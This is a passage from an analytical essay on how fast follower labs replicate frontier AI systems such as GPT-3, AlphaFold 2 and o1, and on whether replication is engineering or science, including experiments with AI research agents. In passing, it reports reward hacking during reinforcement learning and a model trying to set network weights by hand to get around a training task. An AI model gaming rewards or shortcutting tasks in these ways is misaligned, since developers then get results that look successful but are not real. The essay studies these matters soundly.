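The dates of Meta's project suggest that the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. If the project took 78 days and ended in early January 2022, it began in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta then took nearly four more months to publish. Making the model therefore took less than an eighth of the 23 months.

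During those 17 months, Meta trained conventional models with up to 13 billion parameters, which gave it practice, and the chips and software improved. Some of the wait was therefore probably preparation. But there is no record of Meta trying and failing to copy GPT-3 in 2020, and its stated reason for the project, that researchers lacked access to existing models, became more pressing as more companies built such models and kept them closed. The 23-month gap alone doesn't show whether Meta was unable to build the model sooner or had not yet decided to.

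EleutherAI is harder to classify, because its founding goal was to replicate GPT-3 but it stopped at 20 billion parameters, with less than a third of GPT-3's training compute and clearly worse results. One participant said in a LessWrong comment that stopping there was partly a choice, but what the team told Cottier points more towards a lack of money. The group had no funding, a cloud company lent it the chips, and Black said that compute limited it more than talent did. Cottier was 65% confident that with enough chips EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022. If so, a small group had the necessary skill three months before Meta published, and the list of successful replications doesn't show it. Stella Biderman, another leading member, was more cautious. She said the team had tested less than it should have and had probably been a bit lucky, even at 20 billion parameters.

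The end point of the 23 months is also doubtful, because OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard tasks, did worse on three, and gave erratic results on the other three. It also tended to fall behind when the prompt included a few worked examples, and learning from such examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. People who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much weaker in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note to his study accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very probably significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

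On that stricter view, neither of the two explicit attempts had succeeded by the end of 2022, and the lag for an exact replication of GPT-3 was unknown but longer than 23 months. By then DeepMind had shown how to get the same performance from a much smaller model with about a third of the compute. Developers who could afford to copy GPT-3 therefore had little reason to, and an exact replication may never be made.

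## Copying unpublished methods, from AlphaFold 2 to reasoning models

Followers who wanted to copy GPT-3 could start from OpenAI's paper. For AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and o1 in 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI showed what their systems could do but withheld most of the method, so followers had to reimplement it from hints. A university team published its response to AlphaFold 2 about seven months after DeepMind presented the system, and DeepSeek published its response to o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it. Both figures need correcting before they can be used as measures of lag.

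### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, using the same attention mechanism as language models. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and DeepMind described its general design at a conference late that year.

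Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind revealed there:

- The network started from aligned sequences of related proteins, where earlier programs had used statistics computed from them.
- It used attention, which links distant parts of a protein better than the older technique of convolution.
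- One part of the network worked on the sequences and another on a map of distances between amino acids, and the two repeatedly exchanged information.
- A further component adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all the parts together, from the input sequence to the final coordinates.

Epoch AI notes that outsiders didn't know AlphaFold 2's specific architecture, loss functions or training techniques until DeepMind published its paper on 15 July 2021.

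The academic team, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was well placed to guess the rest because its entry had come second at CASP14. It tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. A two-track design like DeepMind's did much better than the laboratory's earlier program. The team then added a third track that processes three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two, whereas AlphaFold 2 processes coordinates only after everything else. This three-track version, RoseTTAFold, was the best that the team tested, and it was partly a reimplementation and partly a new design.

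RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI read their average TM-scores, which measure how similar a predicted structure is to the real one, off a chart as 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was therefore about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Their hardware limited the size of the models they could try, and DeepMind may have had a better architecture or loss function. DeepMind also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes on one chip for a protein of moderate size.

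RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 or nearly twice as much, depending on the chip speed assumed. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold, which trained for four weeks on 64 V100 chips, and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip. At the V100's full 125 trillion, with the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate rises to 5.8 × 10²¹.

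The seven months run from DeepMind's talk to the publication of RoseTTAFold, which came on the same day as DeepMind's own paper. RoseTTAFold had already entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, where in five weeks it beat every other server on 69 of the harder proteins, so a strong team had built it in less than six months. On the other hand, DeepMind had made its contest predictions months before the conference, and RoseTTAFold came close to their accuracy but never matched it.

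### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains of thought. Two charts showed its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rising smoothly with more training and with more time to think. The finished o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck.

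The post did not explain how OpenAI scored the model's attempts during training, which problems it used, or how large the model was. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor chains for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. A rival with the raw chains could have trained its own model on them.

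### The first guesses

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records what one mostly academic team tried in the first four weeks. The team considered matching o1 extremely challenging with the information available, and did not expect to do it. It guessed that the method involved a process reward model, a second network that grades each step of a solution. The researchers built trees of possible steps, including wrong ones, and turned them into long worked solutions in which the writer makes an error, notices it and backtracks. They trained a small math model on only 327 of these solutions. On 500 problems, it scored about eight percentage points higher than the same model trained on direct solutions.

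Qin and colleagues believed this was the most important part of o1 they had worked out. They were right that long solutions with corrections were useful, but they had to construct these by hand or by search, whereas OpenAI had said its model learned through reinforcement learning. In November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported in its title that "simple distillation" was enough to surpass o1-preview. It also proposed a 100-point scale for how openly a team documents its o1 replication, including where its data came from. Without such documentation, outsiders can't tell from a high benchmark score whether a team rebuilt the method or trained on the answers of a model that already used it.

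DeepSeek itself tried two of the popular ideas, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, and dropped both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. Process reward models, which are networks that grade each reasoning step, failed because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether an intermediate step is right. They also invite reward hacking, in which the model in training finds answers that score well without being correct. Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations and uses a second network to estimate which are promising. DeepSeek found that network hard to train, so the model could not keep improving through search.

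Search later helped in *DeepSearch* (2025), which built it into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Fifty further training steps with search brought average accuracy on mathematics tests to 62.95%, compared with 61.78% for 325 further steps without it. But that experiment started from a small model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. In late 2024 a follower had to choose between several plausible methods, and a sensible team could spend weeks on one that did not work for it.

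### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described how it had made the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate.

The procedure is short enough to state in full. The software gives the model a question and an instruction to reason first and answer afterwards, and the model produces 16 attempts. Simple rules score each attempt. A mathematical answer must match the known result, a program must pass its tests, and the reasoning must appear between the right markers. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, the software calculates its advantage,

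Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

and adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct. Each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the question teaches the model nothing, so developers need questions that the model can solve some of the time. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

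DeepSeek published this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in early 2024, before o1. The usual method trains a second large network to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out, which takes memory and works badly when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO compares the attempts with each other instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and after about step 8,000 it began to write "wait" far more often when it rechecked its work. Nobody had shown it examples of this. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read and wrote poor general prose, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

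1. Engineers collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a readable, conversational style. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these. The AIME score of the result was only 59.0%.
2. A round of reinforcement learning used the same kind of rules, plus a reward for keeping to one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
3. The improved model generated many more solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set, which brought the score to 78.1%.
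4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed the rules with reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 finished at 79.8%.

DeepSeek also used the examples from the third stage to train smaller models. Most of the gain in mathematics had come from R1-Zero, and the later stages mainly made the model pleasant and useful in other subjects. DeepSeek said all this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. These figures exclude the base model and the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model whose results led the team to go ahead at full size.

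### How close R1 came

The comparison below uses DeepSeek's own measurements for R1. For o1, it uses the scores OpenAI reported for the 17 December 2024 version, because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
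| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in competition mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek could check answers automatically and had focused its training. Elsewhere it was often behind, including in some outside tests. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found R1 close to human level but below o1 on a task that rewards discovering new combinations of elements. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports results from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, on which no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months, compared with the four months R1 took to match it in mathematics and programming.

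The compute estimates mentioned earlier, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, mostly reflect the training of the base models. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb, applied to the 37 billion parameters in use for each token, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which at a quarter of the chips' peak speed adds about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 3% of the total. Epoch AI reached its figure for o1 by assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference is therefore almost entirely between V3 and an estimate for GPT-4o, and we can infer little from it about how efficiently either company trained its model to reason.

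It is partly uncertain whether DeepSeek did this without OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it included these answers unintentionally. The base model may have learned something from them, but R1-Zero could not have copied o1's raw chains of thought from this text, because it ends in July 2024, before o1 was released.

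### Other followers, and a rumour

DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba released its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview the same month. Google followed with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

Anthropic may have been much quicker than its release date suggests. A footnote in the Epoch AI essay reports hearsay, which it calls plausible, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The footnote doesn't name a source or say how good the result was. Two weeks is enough to show that a method works on an existing model, and Anthropic could then have spent the five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet turning it into a product.

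### What a demonstration is worth to followers

Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, and other runners soon did the same. Epoch AI compares this to AI development, where once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their effort into reproducing it. In its post, OpenAI also attributed the gains to reinforcement learning on chains of thought and showed that they continued as training went on, which gave followers reason to pay for a long training run.

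The dates would cluster in the same way if several laboratories had been about to make the discovery anyway, and there is some evidence that they were. DeepSeek had GRPO before o1, and Qin and colleagues list research going back to 2022 in which models learned from their own successful explanations. We can't separate this explanation from the effect of knowing that o1 worked, because every laboratory that built a reasoning model after September 2024 had heard of it. Both probably helped the followers move quickly, since knowing that a method works helps most when a team already has the parts.

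After the announcement, DeepSeek still had to do a good deal of searching for a method that worked. Its two final runs, for R1-Zero and R1, took 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. It spent the rest of the four months on other work, including failed ideas, pilot runs, preparing data and probably finishing V3, which it released only in December. DeepSeek has not said how much computing the failed ideas used.

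DeepMind told its followers more about AlphaFold 2 than OpenAI did about o1, yet RoseTTAFold fell further short of AlphaFold 2 on its main test than R1 did of o1 in mathematics. One explanation is that a team could get most of R1's gain from a simple combination of a strong base model, hard questions and a reliable check of the answers. AlphaFold 2's accuracy may have depended on many design choices that outsiders had to get right together. If so, how long it takes to copy a secret method depends less on how much the leader reveals than on how many separate things the follower must discover.

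### When the clock starts

OpenAI had finished at least one version of o1 before it announced the model, as probably happened with GPT-3. The 12 September post gives scores for both o1 and the weaker o1-preview that customers received. It also describes another model, which OpenAI had already made by training o1 further on programming problems and had entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

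Followers can also hold back finished work, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, Anthropic needed far less than the five months between the two companies' releases to rebuild the method. DeepSeek was a challenger with strong reason to publish quickly, so it probably held R1 back for less time than OpenAI held back o1. Its true lag was therefore probably longer than four months.

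The lag also depends on the version of o1 chosen for comparison. R1 appeared about a month after the December version, which DeepSeek used, and four months after OpenAI first published scores for o1. R1 beat those first scores on AIME (79.8% against 74.4%) but not on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 77.3%).

### IsoDDE, a method still withheld in 2026

Open-source models modelled on AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, have come close to matching it, according to Briefly's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, an excerpt from a news report. On 10 February 2026 DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs (2026), announced a stronger system called IsoDDE. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports the company's claim that IsoDDE doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in predicting how proteins bind drug-like molecules unlike those in the training data.

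The 27-page technical report released with the announcement gives benchmark results but little about the architecture or training, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Scientific American says this leaves open-source developers guessing how to get similar results. Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Spinoff Reveals 'AlphaFold 4'* (2026) reports that Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals questioned where the gains come from, since Isomorphic Labs has access to proprietary data from drug development. If the data made the difference, a follower who worked out the design could still get worse results.

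IsoDDE also differs from o1 in that outsiders could not use it when it was announced. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* points out that Isomorphic Labs' claims could not be verified without an interface to the model. Rivals can compare their systems with IsoDDE only on the benchmarks that the company chose to report, so even a team that matched it would have trouble proving it.

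## Whether replication is engineering or science

The most useful way to separate engineering from science is by what a team knows when it starts. Meta and DeepSeek both did difficult technical work. Meta's engineers had GPT-3's published design and spent two months keeping their training run going. DeepSeek had only OpenAI's hints about o1, so it had to find a method that worked before it could train R1.

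### What the team does not know at the start

In engineering, a team knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how to reach it, so extra effort predictably raises its chance of success. The work may still be slow, expensive and too difficult for most people. In science, the team doesn't know whether the goal is reachable, or doesn't know the principle for reaching it. Before o1, a lab that wanted a model to reason better could have spent ten times as much on the wrong idea and made no progress.

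Much of a follower's work is gap-filling, which is neither engineering nor science. The follower knows that the goal is reachable and knows the general design, but has to find the missing details by experiment, such as how to mix the training data or how to score a model's attempts. David Baker's laboratory did this when it tried many ways of passing information between the parts of its protein network. Gap-filling can feel just like science to the team doing it, because they form hypotheses, test them and see most of them fail, but they know that an answer exists.

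How long it takes to fill in a design's missing details depends on whether those details affect each other. Suppose a design leaves five choices open, with four plausible options for each. If the team can settle each choice separately, 20 trial runs are enough. If the best option for each choice depends on all the others, the team may have to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Experienced researchers need far fewer trials because they can rule out most combinations in advance.

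The same task can be science for one team and engineering for another. Building a reasoning model was at least partly science for OpenAI, mostly gap-filling for DeepSeek in late 2024, and close to engineering for anyone who started after DeepSeek published its recipe.

### The argument that replication is engineering

The case for calling replication engineering rests on four premises:

1. The basic design of leading models is public.
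2. Once a leader has shown a result, nobody needs to doubt that it can be done.
3. Followers can find the missing details by ordinary experiment.
4. With enough compute and skilled people, success is predictable.

If all four are true, a follower with enough resources can expect to match a leader, and only the time and cost are uncertain.

### Is the basic design public?

This is true of the transformer, the scaling laws and the general stages of training. People also keep improving the design in public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volunteers cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes in May 2025. One of their inventions was Muon, an optimizer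 (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights). Other researchers later found that Muon also helps train much larger models.

Outsiders can't check whether the best closed models still use the public design. If a leader had secretly replaced the transformer with something much better, followers would be refining an inferior design.

The followers' results are evidence against the leaders having a secret design with a large advantage. Anyone can inspect the architecture of an open-weight model, and the best of these models have stayed within months of the closed ones on many tests. If the leaders had such a design, followers using public designs should not have been able to stay this close. The leaders probably do have unpublished improvements, but so far followers seem to have found them or made up for them in other ways.

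That record may not hold for the next big idea. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They published the main ideas behind the first two, but OpenAI withheld most of its method for o1, a reasoning model. The premise holds for the field's foundations but is less reliable for the leaders' recent discoveries.

### Does a shown result remove the doubt?

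In December 2024, shortly after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. He had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI had often gone first. But he was right that the difference lies in what people know before they begin.

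In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a laser at full atmospheric pressure, the TEA laser, early in 1968, but kept it classified for two years. When the laboratory announced it early in 1970, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. The sociologist Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that many laboratories had since built their own versions and that two or three firms were selling them. The news that such a laser was possible can't fully explain these later successes, because the announcement also told the other laboratories about the design.

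A demonstration proves only that the leader could do it with its own data, chips and staff. A follower without Isomorphic Labs' proprietary data, for instance, may be unable to match IsoDDE. A demonstration also doesn't necessarily reveal the principle. If OpenAI had published only o1's test scores, and not the kind of training that produced them, its followers would have known that better reasoning was possible but would still have had to discover how to achieve it. That work would have been science by the definition above, even though OpenAI had already done it.

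A leader that sells access to its model still gives away some clues, because customers can study the model's answers, speed and price. For example, Epoch AI thinks it plausible, based on the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models, that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. So a demonstration shows that a system can be built, at least by a developer with similar means, and usually narrows down how. Altman's remark is true of followers who know what they are copying.

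### Can experiment supply the missing details?

The best-known reason to doubt this is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. If the missing details are tacit, followers will not get them by reading more papers.

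Collins tested this on the TEA laser. He chose it because few laboratories were involved, the work was recent enough for people to remember, and success was easy to recognise, since a laser either works or doesn't. He could interview members of every laboratory involved. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted in the online profile *Collins*, he wrote that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact, and talking to a middleman who had not built one himself was not enough.

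In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described one of the missing details. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show how long the connecting lead should be. Someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would not fire. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up next to the electrode and would have built the same.

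Training a large model has the same problem. A training program with a subtle fault still runs but produces a worse model than it should, so the team may not know that anything is missing. But a follower in AI has advantages that the laser builders lacked. Published training code includes many details that a paper omits, because a program has to contain every setting it uses, whereas a circuit diagram can leave out the length of a lead. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B even recorded the engineers' nightly repairs. Followers can also watch the loss at every step and test ideas on small models, which take less compute.

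In other ways, the laser builders' task was easier. Their equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler type before could build another in a few days, so a laboratory could afford to fail many times. A large training run costs millions of dollars and takes weeks, and some faults appear only at full size. If physicists could not get a £2,000 device working from the literature, a paper is probably not enough to replicate a model that takes thousands of chips to train.

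MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, the bomb would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. People who later wanted one would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that the practical skills could be lost, and also named five countries that had mastered the bomb since the United States first built it.

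Nuclear weapons design resembles model training less than laser building does. Teams around the world routinely train language models, so the skill is unlikely to die out. Developers can also test a finished model the same day, as often as they like, while weapons designers can seldom, if ever, test a finished bomb. The closest parallel in AI would be a newcomer with plenty of money and no one on staff who has ever trained a large model. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument suggests that such a company would have to rediscover a good deal for itself.

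Nuclear weapons also provide evidence on the other side. In the Nth Country Experiment, the subject of Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, a US weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design on paper, but nobody had to build it, so the experiment left out the stage at which the laser builders got stuck.

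Collins's main example is also less of a problem for this premise than it first appears. He believes that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state even in principle, such as whatever lets a pupil recognise that x means the same thing in chalk and in ink. But once somebody had understood why the length of a lead mattered, they could pass it on in a single sentence. The Canadian laboratory also found all these details itself, without a working laser to visit. Collins showed that the published instructions were incomplete. Because laboratories that got stuck could ask others for help, he did not show whether an isolated laboratory would eventually have found the missing detail, or how long it would have taken.

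Some skills come only from practice, such as judging which checkpoint to return to when a training run starts to diverge. Practice takes time, but it doesn't require discovering a new principle. Followers can therefore find the missing details by experiment, though MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending outside their final training runs shows that this work is expensive.

### Do money and skilled people make success predictable?

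Windows Central reports that in 2023, after a talk to investors in India, Altman said it was "totally hopeless" for start-ups with up to about $10 million to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. This is consistent with his later remark about copying if copying is easy only for those who can pay for it. The best test is therefore what happened to followers who had enough money.

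xAI is the most favourable case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, it hired researchers from established laboratories and bought chips on a very large scale, and by February 2025 it had released Grok 3, which scored close to the best models of the day. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and its successor Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If so, xAI used more compute than a developer with better methods would have needed, and made up the difference with money. That is what the premise predicts. But xAI is famous because it succeeded, and a fair test would have to begin with every company that had similar means in 2023 and count how many got as far.

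Meta would be on that list, and it started from a much better position. It had trained OPT-175B and three generations of Llama models, and it owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. The first Llama 4 models did not include a reasoning model, although DeepSeek had published R1's recipe and weights more than two months earlier. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. Meta then went on what Epoch AI calls a "big hiring spree" for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios described as Meta's first model under Alexandr Wang.

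In 2025 Meta had the money, the chips, experienced staff and a public recipe, and it still fell short. Someone who believes the premise could say that Meta must have lacked the right people, but if any failure shows a lack of skill, the premise is impossible to refute. We need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the outcome. Rethink Priorities used one for GPT-3, years of experience in training models with billions of parameters, and Meta had plenty of that experience.

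A better defence is that engineering projects fail too. Bridges are finished late and software projects collapse, so a failed model doesn't show that the work was science. A company with Meta's resources can learn from a failure and try again, so it is more likely to succeed eventually than on any one attempt. Meta released a new model a year after Llama 4. The change of staff, the additional compute, or what other developers had published in the meantime may have mattered most, but we can't tell which from the outside.

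With this correction, the premise is not much help in predicting how long a follower will take. If Meta's experience is typical, one bad generation sets back a rich and experienced follower by about a year, which is longer than most of the lags described so far. Two followers with equal means could easily finish a year apart, even when neither has anything fundamental to discover. Developers can also get quite different results from the same amount of compute.

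### What AI agents can replicate

Researchers can't rerun the history of xAI or Meta under different conditions, but they can give AI agents a replication task and vary how much they tell them. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools, run code and act on the results over many steps. If replication needs two different abilities, carrying out a known plan and working out what the plan leaves out, an agent may have one without the other.

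Zhao and colleagues turned the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets the training script that held one record and tries to match the next. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovers,

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record).

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent's script takes nine, the agent scores 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. Agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% of the speedup when given the change in pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English). The best result, about 46%, came from combining the pseudocode with a plain description and a short mock paper.

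The agents did much better when the experimenters told them what to change, but even then they missed more than half of the gain. Written information did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. Documentation for a tool that the models may never have seen made their results slightly worse. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier scripts, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Small faults in a copy can therefore add up when the copier has to build on its own work.

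Those models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have since improved a great deal at this kind of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments, including one from 2026 in which Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline on the speedrun. The agents could measure their progress after every trial, which makes a long search practical.

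Replicating a whole paper is harder to score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The papers' authors also supplied clarifying notes, which left the agents fewer gaps to fill. In the main test, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% with a program that stopped it from finishing early, and 43.4% in a version of the test that graded only whether the code looked right. The agents were much better at writing plausible code than at reproducing the published results with it.

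Starace and colleagues also gave some of the papers to people with, or studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead early on but improved little after the first hour, and the people had overtaken it after about a day. The agents' scores are out of date, but the human result is still relevant, because skilled people got less than halfway in 48 hours even with the paper, the authors' notes and the knowledge that the result was possible.

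*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) is a more recent attempt, and it describes replication in much the same way as gap-filling. They argue that a paper compresses the research behind it and loses details, so anyone who repeats the work has to explore to recover them. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers by blacking out one results figure at a time, and gave each agent an hour and a seventh of one chip to reproduce the missing figure. The original experiment was often too large for that, so the agent also had to decide how to shrink it while keeping what it was meant to show.

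They then trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. Faraday, a small model with 27 billion parameters, directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which does most of the programming. It beat both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of the tasks from papers on AI for science, which it had not seen. In one task, the agents had to train an older type of neural network to produce a regular rhythm. After the first attempts at training failed, GPT-5.5 tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way of training the network that worked.

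The researchers also tried to get the same improvement by changing only GPT-5.5's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote them 24 times, using the records of earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The final instructions correctly described GPT-5.5's mistakes, but its scores hardly improved. Faraday had learned something from practice that the written advice did not pass on, much as Collins would have expected. However, this is one experiment by the company that built Faraday, and its scores come from an automatic judge that agreed only weakly with human experts (a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts did not agree much with each other either (0.30), on tasks that the researchers had chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them.

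Kirgis and colleagues went beyond replication by giving agents research questions without the answers. The questions came from two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and additional money for chips. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions. They gave the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

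The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding program, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents failed because of poor judgement, whereas nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the question before the experiment had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

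The scores are weak evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The contrast within each run is more convincing, because the same agent was good at the engineering and poor at the research. This suggests that engineering and research are separate abilities, at least in current AI systems. But a task that an agent fails isn't necessarily science. Some of these agents stopped early or lost track of time and money, and a person might find the same task routine.

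None of these experiments tested an agent on the usual problem for a follower in AI, which is to match a system that clearly works but whose method is secret. In the table-data run, the agent tried several detectors without success and then argued that no such detector could exist. A follower that had seen a leader's detector work would have had good reason to keep looking. The experiments also used at most a few chips at a time, so they don't show whether an agent could handle two months of hardware failures on a thousand-chip cluster.

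### The verdict for each kind of replication

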